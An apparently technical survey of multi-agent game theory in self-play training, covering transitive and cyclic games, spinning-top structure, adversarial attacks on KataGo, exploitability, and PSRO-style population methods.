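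Cebra and Strang's result requires a non-zero self-play gradient where the agents cluster. Where the gradient is zero, as at an equilibrium inside the set of agents, the transitive part can shrink as fast as the cyclic part. Cycles can then persist however similar the agents become, provided they differ in more than one trait. In the disc game, three agents equally spaced around the centre play rock-paper-scissors at any distance from it, although the margins become tiny as the agents approach the centre.

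### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

Most contests have both a transitive and a cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every functional-form game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a cyclic game, each agent's results average to zero over all opponents, so wins against some come with losses against others.

The proof constructs the two parts by giving each agent v a rating f(v), equal to its average result against every agent in W. These ratings average to zero because each pairing contributes opposite amounts to the two agents. The transitive part is f(v) − f(w), and the cyclic part is the remainder of φ. Agent v's average result in the transitive part is f(v) minus the average rating of zero, which equals its average result in φ. Every agent's average in the cyclic part is therefore zero.

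In one example game, A beats B and C by 3 points each, and B beats C by 12. If each player is also counted as tying with itself, the average results are 2 for A, 3 for B and −5 for C.

| Pairing | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| B against C | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| C against A | −3 | −7 | 4 |

This game has no cycles, yet the decomposition gives it a substantial cyclic part in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The transitive part also ranks B above A, although A beats B in the actual game. The decomposition preserves the sizes of the results on average, but it can change who beats whom. Vadori and Savani prove that the same thing can happen with m-Elo, a rating method that also starts by averaging. They add that another standard decomposition can split an ordinally transitive game into two parts that are both cyclic.

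The split does put some limits on cycles. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their products sum to zero over all pairings, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole game. Here the squared sizes are 114 and 48 out of 162, so the cyclic share is about 30%. Cebra and Strang show that three agents cannot form a cycle if the cyclic share is at most one third, and must form one if it is above two thirds. Between those values, either is possible.

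The sizes of the transitive and cyclic parts also depend on which agents we average over. Balduzzi and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors with two identical copies of scissors, though they use it to make a different point. If all four agents count equally, rock's average result is ¼, because it beats both copies, and paper's is −¼, because it loses to both. The game now has a transitive part that ranks rock above paper, even though the extra copy adds no new behaviour. The split also depends on how we measure results. The Elo example with win rates of 75%, 75% and 90% has a cyclic part if we use probabilities, but none if we use log odds.

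For these reasons, we can't use the theorem to predict what self-play will do. Self-play can progress despite a large cyclic part, as in the game between A, B and C, and even a tiny cyclic part can still dominate late in training. In a simple version of the cigar-shaped game described by Balduzzi and colleagues, each agent has a skill level between −100 and 100 and a position in a disc of radius 1. The result of a match is the difference in skill plus the result of the disc game between the two positions. If agents are spread evenly over all skill levels and positions, the squared size of the transitive part is about 53,000 times that of the cyclic part.

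Suppose an agent starts with a skill of 0 and a position away from the centre of the disc, and trains by self-play with very small gradient steps. Its skill rises at a constant rate while its position circles the disc, completing about 16 laps by the time its skill reaches the limit of 100. Until then, every checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, because the gain in skill always outweighs any loss in the disc game. After that, the disc game alone decides which of the new checkpoints wins. The agent keeps beating its latest predecessor, but half a lap later it begins to lose to checkpoints saved when its skill first reached the limit.

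## How cyclic real games are, and what self-play did in them

In the cigar-shaped game, the disc is equally wide at every level of skill, so self-play cycles once skill reaches its limit. Games that people play for fun may have a shape that suits self-play better. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in such games form a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how much strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The shape is widest at middling strength and narrow at both ends.

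Czarnecki and colleagues argue that for a game to be interesting, practice must help, so stronger players must usually beat weaker ones. There must also be several styles of play, so that players of similar skill can counter each other. The researchers expect style to matter less as players approach the best play. They also expect few strategies to be so weak that they lose to everything.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain enormous cycles. In noughts and crosses, for any table specifying which of 47 strategies should beat which, we can build 47 strategies that produce exactly those results. Each strategy signals its own number with its early moves, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and then wins or loses on purpose, as the table requires. In Go, each player can signal about 1,000 bits by filling half the board in a chosen order,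 so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

Training is unlikely to produce strategies that deliberately lose when they see a signal, and Czarnecki and colleagues agree that people are unlikely to play them. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that learners encounter them.

### Measuring the width of the top

Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape with a method they call Nash clustering. It starts with a table of results between all the agents in a sample and finds a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one agent from the table. The agents picked in this equilibrium form the first cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the process with the rest until no agents remain. Earlier clusters are stronger, and larger clusters indicate more cycling.

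Suppose a champion beats everyone, three middling players beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, and all four beat a novice. The first equilibrium uses only the champion. Once the champion is removed, the next equilibrium is an even mixture of the three middling players, and the novice forms the last cluster. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends like a spinning top.

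A cluster can also be large without containing a cycle. When several equilibria exist, the method picks the one that spreads probability most evenly, so perfect players who always draw with each other end up in one cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues note that this may make the upper end look wider than necessary.

Their second measure is the number of three-agent cycles that each agent belongs to. A cycle through an agent needs one opponent that it beats and one that beats it, so the count can't exceed the agent's wins multiplied by its losses. Among 1,000 agents, one that beats 500 others can belong to up to 249,500 cycles, but one that beats 990 can belong to at most 8,910. A plot of this maximum against win rate therefore tapers at both ends in any game.

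The shape affects how many opponents a learner needs in training. In the five-player example, a learner that trains against only one middling player may become the middling player that counters it. If it has to beat all three middling players, it must become the champion. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a stronger cluster. Learners should therefore need many varied opponents at middling skill and fewer near the top.

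They tested this with a simulated learner that kept a population of fixed size. It started with the weakest agents in the table and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. In the real games, small populations cycled, but above a critical size the learner almost always reached the best agents. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game with Elo-style results.

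### How much of the shape comes from the sample

The study covers StarCraft II and eight small board games: noughts and crosses, a reversed version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each board game, the researchers created 2,000 agents by running standard search programs at various strengths with 50 random seeds each. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game on average.

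The choice of agents probably accounts for some of the taper. Of the 2,000 agents, 900 search for ways to lose, which helps fill in the lower point. At the upper end, one of the main search programs uses its random seed only when it can't search to the end of the game. In noughts and crosses, a nine-move search always reaches the end, so all 50 seeds give the same agent.

A game built from random numbers can also have the spinning-top shape. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues build one by drawing each agent's rating from a bell curve and adding noise to every result. Most agents have ratings near the middle, and the noise forms cycles mainly where many agents have similar ratings. Any sample with more agents in the middle than at the extremes could show the same effect.

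The StarCraft data come from 900 agents that DeepMind's AlphaStar system produced during training. According to the paper, the data reflect the shape of AlphaStar's training population and not necessarily that of StarCraft. The later agents trained to beat the earliest ones, which therefore look as though they were trying to lose.

Still, the shape is probably not just an artefact. The same measure gives a different profile for Blotto, in which players divide units between several fields, with clusters that keep growing as strength increases. For noughts and crosses, the researchers also calculated, without sampling, the cycle length that the signalling argument guarantees among players who search to a given depth. This length falls quickly as depth increases. But it is only a minimum for the longest cycle, and none of the nine cases is chess or full-sized Go.

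### Human chess and Xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, applied both measures to games between people. They collected over a billion games from two online servers, but sampled only 120,000 a month from the larger, Lichess. To keep the table of results manageable, they grouped players by Elo rating and treated each group as one agent. Cluster sizes and cycle counts peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. The simulated learner converged when its population had at least 50 groups.

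Grouping players by rating hides much of what the study was meant to measure. An attacking player and a defensive player with the same rating are in the same group, so any cycles between their styles average out.

The cycles between groups may be partly chance. A 10-point difference in rating predicts an average score of only about 0.03, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. With 100 decisive games between two groups, chance typically shifts that average by about 0.1, so the lower-rated group would come out ahead nearly 40% of the time. Where two groups had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can't form cycles. Missing pairings are most likely at extreme ratings, where there are few players. The method could therefore find more cycles at middle ratings even if human chess had none.

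Sanjaya and colleagues also point out that the peak matches the ratings where most players are, and suggest that cycles are one reason players get stuck there. The match fits equally well with the method finding more cycles wherever it has more games.

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found a similar shape. Chance is a bigger problem with so few games, because even 50 rating groups would form 1,225 pairs, with an average of about eight games each.

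They also report a cycle among three saved versions of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. This is more direct evidence because it compares individual agents. But the pairings had as few as 100 games, which leaves an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way. The 54% result could easily come from an even match, in which case there may be no cycle.

Their own program, JiangJun, learned by playing against a weighted population of its past versions, and it beat the AlphaZero-style program in over 85% of games. The researchers then trained opponents to beat each program. These opponents won 8.4% of games against JiangJun and 25.5% against the AlphaZero-style program, so JiangJun was harder to exploit, at least for opponents trained this way.

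### Why plain self-play worked for AlphaZero but not for AlphaStar

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against the latest version of itself, without using human games. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time.

AlphaZero combines self-play with tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. Its network learns to predict both the move the search ranks highest and the eventual winner. Since the search usually plays better than the network alone, it gives the network a target to improve towards even when the opponent is an exact copy.

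Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search also starts an agent high on the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in. AlphaZero's success fits this, but it isn't independent evidence that games have this shape, because their comparison of systems assumes the shape and also assumes that the systems found nearly the best agents possible.

Chess, Xiangqi and Go are also games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. In principle, we could solve a finite game of this kind by working backwards from the final positions, and the resulting optimal strategy never needs to randomise. An optimal player can't lose overall across a pair of games in which the players swap colours. Every member of a cycle loses to some other member, so only imperfect players can form one.

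In StarCraft II, players see only part of the map, and the best strategy may have to be unpredictable. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, abandoned plain self-play because it can chase cycles without making progress. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league with three kinds of agent:

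- Main agents are the ones meant to become strong. They play against themselves and past members of the league, and they face the opponents they find hardest most often.
- Main exploiters train against the main agents to find their current weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Exploiters don't have to be good all-round players. If an exploiter finds a trick that beats a main agent, the main agent keeps facing that trick until it learns to counter it. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest human rank, with all three of the game's races.

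The researchers also trained reduced versions of the system on one map with one match-up. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' ratings and made the league as a whole harder to exploit. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated nearly as high as agents that also faced past opponents, but they were more likely to lose the ability to beat some earlier version.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

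KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy's own network to predict its replies. The attacker had no access to the network's weights and played under the normal rules.

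The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then attacked the protected version and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The researchers call this a "cyclic" attack because of the shape of the stones, not because of any cycle in who beats whom. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

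Training the ring attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, well above what KataGo needs to play better than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

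### Three defences and how they failed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences.

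In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the transformer program played at roughly the level of top professionals.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
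|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring training | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
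| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, in that the new ring attacker almost never beat the nine-round version once KataGo searched more deeply. But every program lost a large share of games to at least one attacker, and training the attacker often took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. The new ring attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round version.

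The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

### A cycle in Go or a gap in the network

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. The margins in this cycle are far too large to be chance, unlike those in the Xiangqi cycle. Wang and colleagues present it as evidence against the idea that contests between highly skilled players are mostly transitive. Nash clustering applied to just these three players would put KataGo and the amateur in the same cluster. The board-game samples in the spinning-top study contained no agents trained to beat a particular opponent, so they were unlikely to reveal a cycle like this.

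The cycle has two possible explanations. Go might be like rock-paper-scissors, where any strategy that beats one opponent can be beaten by another. Or KataGo's network may not have learned how to judge ring-shaped groups, in which case a better network could fix the weakness without creating a new one.

The evidence suggests that KataGo loses to the ring attack because of a gap in its network, rather than because Go is cyclic. Go has an optimal strategy that no opponent can exploit, so the game doesn't force every player to have a weakness. KataGo is also confident just before it loses, which shows that it misjudges the position, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player can understand the game perfectly and still lose with rock. People can easily learn to defend against the attack.

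The nine rounds of attack and defence also look unlike rock-paper-scissors, where beating the latest opponent can mean losing to an earlier one. With at least 16 visits per move, each new KataGo defender could typically beat all the attackers before it. The attackers therefore had to find new variations.

Self-play probably helped create the gap. If neither copy of KataGo has learned to attack a ring, neither loses training games by misjudging one. But a lack of suitable opponents can't be the whole explanation, because networks that had trained on many ring positions still lost to slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these variations no harder to defend against.

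The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play but don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. Their experiments can't separate the two, because all the programs they attacked had learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether KataGo's training in 2025 and 2026 has fixed the vulnerability.

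Finding new attacks was the main bottleneck in the nine-round experiment, taking 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attacks that take less computing power to find, so that a defender can train against many more of them. Both teams also suggest methods that train against a population of opponents, such as policy-space response oracles, but neither tested them on Go.

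## Exploitability and population measures as substitute objectives

The attacks on KataGo tested how much an opponent trained to beat it could win. Exploitability formalises this measure and, in two-player zero-sum games, gives training a well-defined target even when the game has no potential function and the agents have no consistent ranking.

### One number for both players

Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when the players use strategies x and y, so that the second player's payoff is −u(x, y). By switching to a best response, the first player gains max u(x′, y) − u(x, y), where the maximum is over all strategies x′. The second player gains u(x, y) − min u(x, y′). When we add the two gains, u(x, y) cancels:

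exploitability(x, y) = max u(x′, y) − min u(x, y′)

When both players always play rock, the two terms are 1 and −1, which gives an exploitability of 2. When both play the uniform mixture, both terms and the exploitability are 0. Some papers report half this total, so figures from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem explains why this is a sound target. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff the second player can hold them to. This number is the value of the game, and it is 0 if the game is symmetric. The first term of the formula is never below the value and the second is never above it, so exploitability is zero only when both terms equal the value. Each player's strategy then secures the value against every opponent.

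In a two-player zero-sum game, each equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game, whatever strategy it was trained with. If (x, y) and (x*, y*) are both equilibria, then so are (x, y*) and (x*, y), so equilibrium strategies from separate training runs are interchangeable. This is not true of agents that must agree on which side of a corridor to use. The guarantee also weakens only gradually away from equilibrium. If a pair of strategies has an exploitability of 0.1, each player's guaranteed payoff is at most 0.1 below the value.

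In a game with a payoff table, exploitability is a convex function of the players' probabilities, so every local minimum is a global one. For small games, linear programming finds the minimum directly. When the players are neural networks, exploitability is generally not convex in the weights, and even evaluating it is hard.

### Why weak attackers give low estimates

Calculating the exact exploitability requires a best response to each player. In a large game, finding even an approximate one can take a full reinforcement learning run. To track exploitability during training, a developer has to repeat this for many checkpoints.

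An attacker that falls short of a best response makes the exploitability estimate too low. Suppose we test two always-rock players using attackers that can play only rock or scissors. Neither attacker gains anything, so the estimate is 0, although the true figure is 2. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) expresses full exploitability as exploitability against the strategies discovered so far plus an error term, which is the extra amount that the best undiscovered replies would earn. If a developer can guarantee that the two attackers' payoffs are within ε₁ and ε₂ of the best possible, the estimate is wrong by at most ε₁ + ε₂. Deep reinforcement learning rarely provides such a guarantee.

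Training curves for approximate exploitability can be hard to interpret. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) trained agents for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and estimated exploitability from the performance of each newly trained attacker. This estimate fell during training, but it would also have fallen if reinforcement learning had become worse at finding the strongest replies. The agents also won 71% of games on average against the existing programs, which is separate evidence of their strength.

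### How players that cycle can reach the target

Exploitability can reach zero even if the players never stop changing their actions. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors using fictitious play, each choosing the best reply to the average of the other's past play. They start on rock and keep their current action whenever it ties for best. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on.

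| Rounds played | Average share of rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 19 | 0.53, 0.16, 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 31 | 0.32, 0.48, 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 571 | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 | 0.07 |

The players' current strategies have an exploitability of 2 in every round, because each player plays a single action. The cycle never ends, but each run of one action becomes a smaller share of the history, so the players' average strategies approach one third on each action. The exploitability of these averages can still rise from one round to the next, as it does from 0.44 after nine rounds to 0.6 after ten.

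Averaging works because of a simple link with regret, a player's shortfall against its best fixed action. Over T rounds, the best fixed action against the opponent's actual play is also the best response to the opponent's average play. When we add the two players' regrets, the payoffs that they actually earned cancel, because the game is zero-sum. What remains is T times the exploitability of the averages:

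exploitability of the averages = (first player's total regret + second player's total regret) / T

Any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than the training time T therefore drives the players' average strategies towards equilibrium. Exponential weights in continuous time keeps total regret below a fixed limit, so the exploitability of the average strategies shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by T, even while the players' current strategies cycle forever.

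Such training has to output the average of the agent's versions, not the latest one. Averaging neural networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour, so a developer can instead save every checkpoint and pick one at random before each game. Neural fictitious self-play trains a second network to imitate the agent's past best responses. This requires storing past actions, and McAleer and colleagues warn that the store may become prohibitively large.

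### Double oracle, step by step

Fictitious play gives every past strategy equal weight, including those from the start of training. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game. It keeps a population of strategies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game in which the players may use only strategies from their populations.
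2. Find each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, searching the full game.
3. Add these best responses to the populations, or stop if neither improves on the current mixture.

*Pipeline PSRO* illustrates the process with a game of rock-paper-scissors that has a fourth strategy, which beats each of the others by 0.4. Self-play can miss this strategy because the best reply to any single strategy is the one that beats it by 1. Double oracle finds it once it responds to an equal mix of the first three.

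| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response in the full game | Exploitability of that mixture | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper, earning 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors, earning 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Fourth strategy, earning 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All four | Fourth strategy | None earns more than 0 | 0 | 0 |

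When double oracle stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the mixture is an equilibrium of that game. It must stop in a finite game, because each new best response is a strategy that the populations lacked.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend this to games too large to write out. Reinforcement learning finds approximate best responses, and simulated matches fill in the payoff table for the population. AlphaStar's league is a related method. Because the responses are approximate, the guarantee covers only strategies the learner can find. If training fails to discover the fourth strategy, PSRO stops at an even mixture of the other three.

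The number of rounds can also be very large. A player who faces 20 separate decisions with two options each has about a million pure strategies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows how to construct symmetric games with an unbeaten strategy that a class of PSRO methods can't reach until every other strategy is in the population. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites a proof that double oracle can take exponentially many rounds in games with sequences of moves. These are worst cases, and double oracle often stops much earlier.

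### When exploitability rises during training

Developers usually have to stop PSRO before it finishes, and the mixture they have at that point may be worse than the one they started with. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a three-strategy game. The row player's payoffs below come from the paper.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
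| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Double oracle starts with A, which B beats by 1, so exploitability is 2. With A and B in the population, the equilibrium mixture is B alone. But C beats B by 2, so exploitability rises to 4. If C beat B by 100, exploitability would rise to 200. This illustrates the warning in *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) that the mixture can be arbitrarily exploitable before the method finishes.

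The mixture is fragile because the method chooses it using only opponents in the population. McAleer and colleagues' anytime version chooses the mixture that does best against its strongest opponent in the full game. When the population is A and B, that mixture plays A two thirds of the time and B one third, and B and C each earn ⅔ against it. Exploitability is then 4/3, lower than at the start. It can't rise in later rounds, because every earlier mixture is still available.

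*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines population exploitability as the lowest exploitability of any mixture of a population's strategies. In finite games with exact best responses, ordinary PSRO never raises this number and eventually reduces it to zero. It is close to being an objective for PSRO in the progress sense, but it can stay level for a while, as it does at 0.8 in the four-strategy game.

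Finding the least exploitable mixture requires searching outside the population, which takes a lot of computation. The anytime method for large games therefore trains an attacker and adjusts the mixture at the same time. This version doesn't guarantee that exploitability won't rise, although it tended not to in McAleer and colleagues' experiments.

### Comparing whole populations

Exploitability measures a population against every possible opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues also define relative population performance, which needs only the results between two populations. One player picks a mixture of agents from population P, the other picks a mixture from population Q, and the score is P's average result when both choose optimally.

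Suppose that, in rock-paper-scissors, P contains rock and paper, and Q contains all three actions. Against Q's best play, P does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, but it still loses by ⅓ on average. If P gains scissors, its score rises to 0. In a monotonic game, where one rating per agent determines every result, the measure compares the best agent in each population.

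Adding agents can never lower a population's score against a fixed opponent population, because the old mixture of agents is still available. The same is true whenever the new population's span (the set of all mixtures of its agents) contains the old population's span. Progress in rock-paper-scissors can therefore be defined for a population, although it cannot be defined for a single agent. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that their Nash clusters, the layers of the spinning top, are also ordered by this measure.

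The measure does not distinguish between populations that both contain an equilibrium of the full game, since these always score 0 against each other. In the disc game, a small triangle of agents around the centre and a larger one near the edge both contain a mixture equivalent to the centre, so they tie. But the outer agents win by wider margins, so they can beat a fixed opponent by more.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose effective diversity to capture this difference. Let pᵢ be agent i's probability in the population's equilibrium mixture. When there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads probability most evenly. The effective diversity is

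d = sum over all i and j of pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

where φ(i, j) is the result of agent i against agent j. In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine ordered pairs are wins by 1, and each pair has weight 1/9, so d is ⅓. If the winning margins are half as large, d falls to ⅙. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that agent, and d is 0. The measure ignores agents outside the equilibrium mixture, so a population can't raise its score by adding agents that merely lose in unusual ways.

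### The rectified response

PSRO stops expanding a population once its span contains an equilibrium, because no new agent can then beat the equilibrium mixture. In the disc game, this can happen while the agents are still in a small triangle around the centre.

Balduzzi and colleagues designed the rectified Nash response so that training would not stall. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains only against the agents it beats or ties with, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. In the disc game, rock gets better at beating scissors, and the triangle formed by the three agents expands. Training agents against those that beat them has the opposite effect. Rock learns to cope with paper by becoming more like scissors, and the triangle shrinks as the three agents become more alike.

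They tested the method on two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player divided 10 coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area won it. The winner of the most areas won the game. In differentiable Lotto, each player placed servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who favoured nearby servers. The researchers compared four methods, allowing each the same number of calls to the training routine:

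- self-play
- responding to a uniform mixture of the population, as in fictitious play
- responding to the equilibrium mixture, as in PSRO
- the rectified response

The rectified response had positive relative population performance against the other three across a wide range of training budgets. Responding to the uniform mixture and to the equilibrium mixture did about equally well, and self-play did worst. In Lotto, the area that the agents' results spanned in a two-dimensional plot grew in every round only under the rectified response.

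Part of self-play's poor result came from the scoring, which matched the single agent it outputs against whole populations. When every agent that self-play had produced was kept, it was still the worst method in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, it slightly outperformed both the uniform and the equilibrium responses. In games with strong cycles, self-play may discover useful strategies and then lose them, so that saving its checkpoints recovers much of what the latest agent lacks.

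The main comparison measured the populations only against each other, so it does not show how strong any of them were in absolute terms. Blotto with 10 coins and three areas has only 66 possible allocations, so researchers could calculate exploitability exactly.

### Why the rectified response can miss the best strategy

McAleer and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that the rectified response can fail on rock-paper-scissors with the fourth strategy. Suppose the population already contains rock, paper and scissors in equal proportions. Rock beats scissors and ties with itself, so it trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Against this mixture, rock earns 0.5 and the fourth strategy only 0.4, so rock doesn't change. Paper and scissors don't change either, for the same reason. The method stops without finding the fourth strategy, which beats everything in the population. Ordinary double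 oracle finds it in the next round.

This calculation follows the description in Balduzzi and colleagues' text. Their pseudocode uses a slightly different objective, which counts a candidate's wins against the whole mixture and treats its losses as zero. Under that rule, the fourth strategy scores 0.4 and the other three score ⅓ each, so the method would find the fourth. But if the fourth strategy beat the others by only 0.3, this version would miss it too.

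The failure also appeared in experiments. McAleer and colleagues found that the rectified response rarely converged to an approximate equilibrium in random symmetric games and never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) found that it stopped early at a highly exploitable mixture in Kuhn poker, a smaller game. To the researchers' surprise, it didn't make the population's behaviour more diverse. They caution that Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method for symmetric games, and neither poker game is symmetric. Asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, though, because the four-strategy counterexample is symmetric.

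### Is equilibrium the right goal?

One response to these failures is that the rectified response was meant to do more than find an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game guarantees at least a tie on average, but it may not exploit weak opponents. For example, the uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors earns an average of 0 against someone who always plays rock, while paper earns 1.

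Balduzzi and colleagues argue that learning should discover a game's strategic components and master each of them. A population with this knowledge could play the equilibrium mixture against a stranger and switch to a stronger reply once it recognised a weakness. They point out that adding a move that always forces a tie makes an equilibrium trivial to find. An agent that always plays that move has zero exploitability but has learned nothing about the rest of the game, which may be as rich as before. On this view, training should keep generating new opponents and objectives even after it has found an equilibrium.

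In repeated rock-paper-scissors, an agent can be hard to exploit without being good at winning. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a learning agent from earlier work that was very hard for a population of other agents to exploit but earned almost nothing against them. It did worse than a bot that played at random on a score that combined the two measures.

However, exploiting others can make an agent exploitable itself. An agent that plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each gains ¼ per game on average against always-rock, but loses ¼ against always-scissors. If it may face a determined attacker, it has good reason to give up that gain to avoid the loss.

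Critics also argue that diversity can grow without any gain in useful skill. Most diversity methods for PSRO reward a new agent when its results differ from those of existing agents. Yao and colleagues prove that widening the range of results a population spans is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability, and they warn that rewarding it can encourage an agent to lose on purpose.

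One of their counterexamples gives the first player improved versions of rock, paper and scissors, each of which also beats the ordinary version of the same action. The opponent has only the ordinary actions. The first player's population contains ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and can guarantee an average of 0.2. The opponents it has met so far play only rock, paper or a mixture of the two. Two candidates could join the population:

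| Candidate | Results unlike those of existing agents? | Guaranteed payoff after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Improved scissors | No | 0.33 |
| Even mixture of ordinary and improved rock | Yes | 0.20 |

Improved scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors against the opponents met so far, because it does better only against scissors. A method that rewards unusual results therefore favours the rock mixture, which never does better than improved rock and sometimes does worse.

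This criticism applies more strongly to methods that reward a wider range of results than to effective diversity, which ignores losses. But Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in their own method, which is that if every agent has a specific weakness, the rectified response may produce a large population of specialists, each with a trick that works on only one opponent. The four-strategy counterexample is also a problem for the open-ended view, since a population that lacks a strategy that beats all its members has not discovered the game's most important component.

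Yao and colleagues propose rewarding differences in behaviour instead of differences in results, by giving each new agent a bonus for acting unlike any mixture of the existing ones. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) also favours this approach because it enlarges the set of mixtures available to the player. A larger set can't raise population exploitability, but it may not lower it. For example, the useless rock mixture in the table behaves differently from everything in the population, so adding it would enlarge the set without improving the guarantee.

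The bonus for new behaviour helped in experiments. Yao and colleagues' method reached lower exploitability than the other PSRO methods they tested on Leduc poker and on a table of results between 888 StarCraft II agents. In Goofspiel, a larger card game where the researchers couldn't calculate exploitability in every round, the method's final agents won 62% of games on average against those of three other methods. The best weight on the bonus varied between games but was usually above zero.

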